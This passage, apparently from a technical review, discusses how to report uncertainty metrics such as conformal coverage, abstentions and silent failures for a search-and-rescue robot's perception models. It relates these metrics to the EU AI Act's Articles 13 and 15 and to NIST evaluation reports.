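It is also useful to break coverage down by the size of the prediction set. Argüello Ron and colleagues suggest that a robot act on sets with one class and refer larger sets to an operator. Suppose 80% of sets contain every class and are always right, and the other 20% contain one class and are right half the time. Overall coverage is 90%, but the robot is wrong in half of the cases where it acts alone. Size-stratified coverage, which Angelopoulos and Bates also recommend, would show this. The search-and-rescue study gives the distribution of set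 sizes but not the coverage at each size.

A team may not think to test the condition under which coverage fails. It can train a second model to predict from the image which prediction sets will leave out the correct answer, then test those predictions on new images. If they are better than chance, coverage depends on something visible in the image. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) warns that some existing measures of uneven coverage can mislead and proposes more robust ones. Its open-source package, covmetrics, computes both the existing measures and the new ones.

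### What to report

Argüello Ron and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy together with ECE, emission coverage, and the coverage and size of the prediction sets. It is also worth reporting abstentions, where the system declines to answer, and silent failures, which Chenni and colleagues count separately from empty sets.

| Figure | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often the top answer is right, among cases with an answer |
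| ECE | How far confidence is from accuracy |
| Emission coverage | How much of the input gets an answer |
| Conformal coverage | How often the set contains the truth |
| Set size | Whether the sets are small enough to act on |
| Abstentions | How often the system hands over to a person or a fallback |
| Silent failures | How often it gives a plausible set that is wrong |

Each of these figures needs a stated denominator to be meaningful. Suppose that in a test with 1,000 real objects, the detector misses 150 and the system abstains on another 100. It outputs sets for the remaining 750, of which 700 contain the truth and 50 do not. Coverage is 93% among the output sets but only 70% among all objects. The 50 silent failures are 6.7% of the output sets and 5% of all objects. The 150 missed objects may be more dangerous than either kind of wrong answer, since nothing marks their position.

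Test reports should give the abstention rate alongside coverage. *Beyond Confidence* (Kumar, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) uses one threshold to build prediction sets and another to decide when to abstain. It tests this method on image and lidar benchmarks with artificial rain, fog, snow and motion blur. As conditions worsened, coverage for camera images stayed above 90%, while abstentions rose from 13.5% to 63.4%. If that coverage applies only to cases the system answered, it could give a correct set in as few as a third of all cases. Abstaining that often may be right in heavy snow, but readers could not tell from the coverage figure alone that it was happening.

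The report should also state the number of independent groups, where the real images came from, whether any labels from real data were used to set the threshold, and which conditions the test left out. For an adaptive method, it should state where the ground-truth labels came from during the test and where they will come from after deployment.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

Argüello Ron and colleagues relate their recommendations to the EU AI Act. The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires a high-risk AI system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must state its accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and the known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. When appropriate, they must also include information on the training and test data.

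The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires a system to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness consistently throughout its life. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in its surroundings, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. The article does not specify a metric, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

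Neither article mentions confidence calibration, emission coverage or conformal prediction. Argüello Ron and colleagues argue that the accuracy requirements are actionable only if developers also disclose calibration and emission coverage. Their interpretation of the law is reasonable because Article 13 also requires the instructions to be complete and clear. Instructions that listed 98.5% accuracy without mentioning that the segmenter labels 1% of the pixels would be hard to defend under that requirement. But a developer could probably meet it with other metrics that show the same limitation.

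As of December 2026, these requirements do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

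Under the same regulation, Articles 13 and 15 will not apply directly to robots that count as machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission must also take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes the detailed rules for civil aviation.

Whether a search-and-rescue robot is high-risk depends on its use and on the product it belongs to, and Argüello Ron and colleagues do not claim to have settled this for theirs. Under the amended definition, a component is a safety component if its failure would endanger people, but not if it only improves convenience or performance. A terrain classifier that determines where a heavy robot steps near casualties could well be a safety component.

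### What the NIST reports ask for

The study also cites two reports from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a system's accuracy on a fixed set of test items, from generalized accuracy, which is its accuracy on all similar items. Generalized accuracy has more uncertainty because the test items are only a sample. NIST's announcement of the publication, *New Report*, urges evaluators to say which of the two they are measuring and to disclose their statistical assumptions.

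Keller and colleagues demonstrate their methods on 22 language models and three question-answering benchmarks, not on perception models. The advice to combine tempered scores with ACI comes from Argüello Ron and colleagues, although they describe it as aligned with NIST's guidance. The other report, NIST AI 800-2, also concerns language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the report's practices as voluntary.

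The distinction in NIST AI 800-3 still carries over to perception. Keller and colleagues recommend models that give each test item its own level of difficulty. For a coverage test, a simple version is

log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = μ + uᵢ

where pᵢ is the chance that a prediction set in image i contains the truth, μ sets the typical level and uᵢ is the image's own difficulty. The spread of the uᵢ shows how much coverage varies between images, and therefore how uncertain it is for new ones. An engineer could add a similar term for each arena, but estimating its spread takes several arenas. The search-and-rescue study has only one, so even its grouped intervals apply to further photographs of that arena and cannot say how either model would perform at another site.
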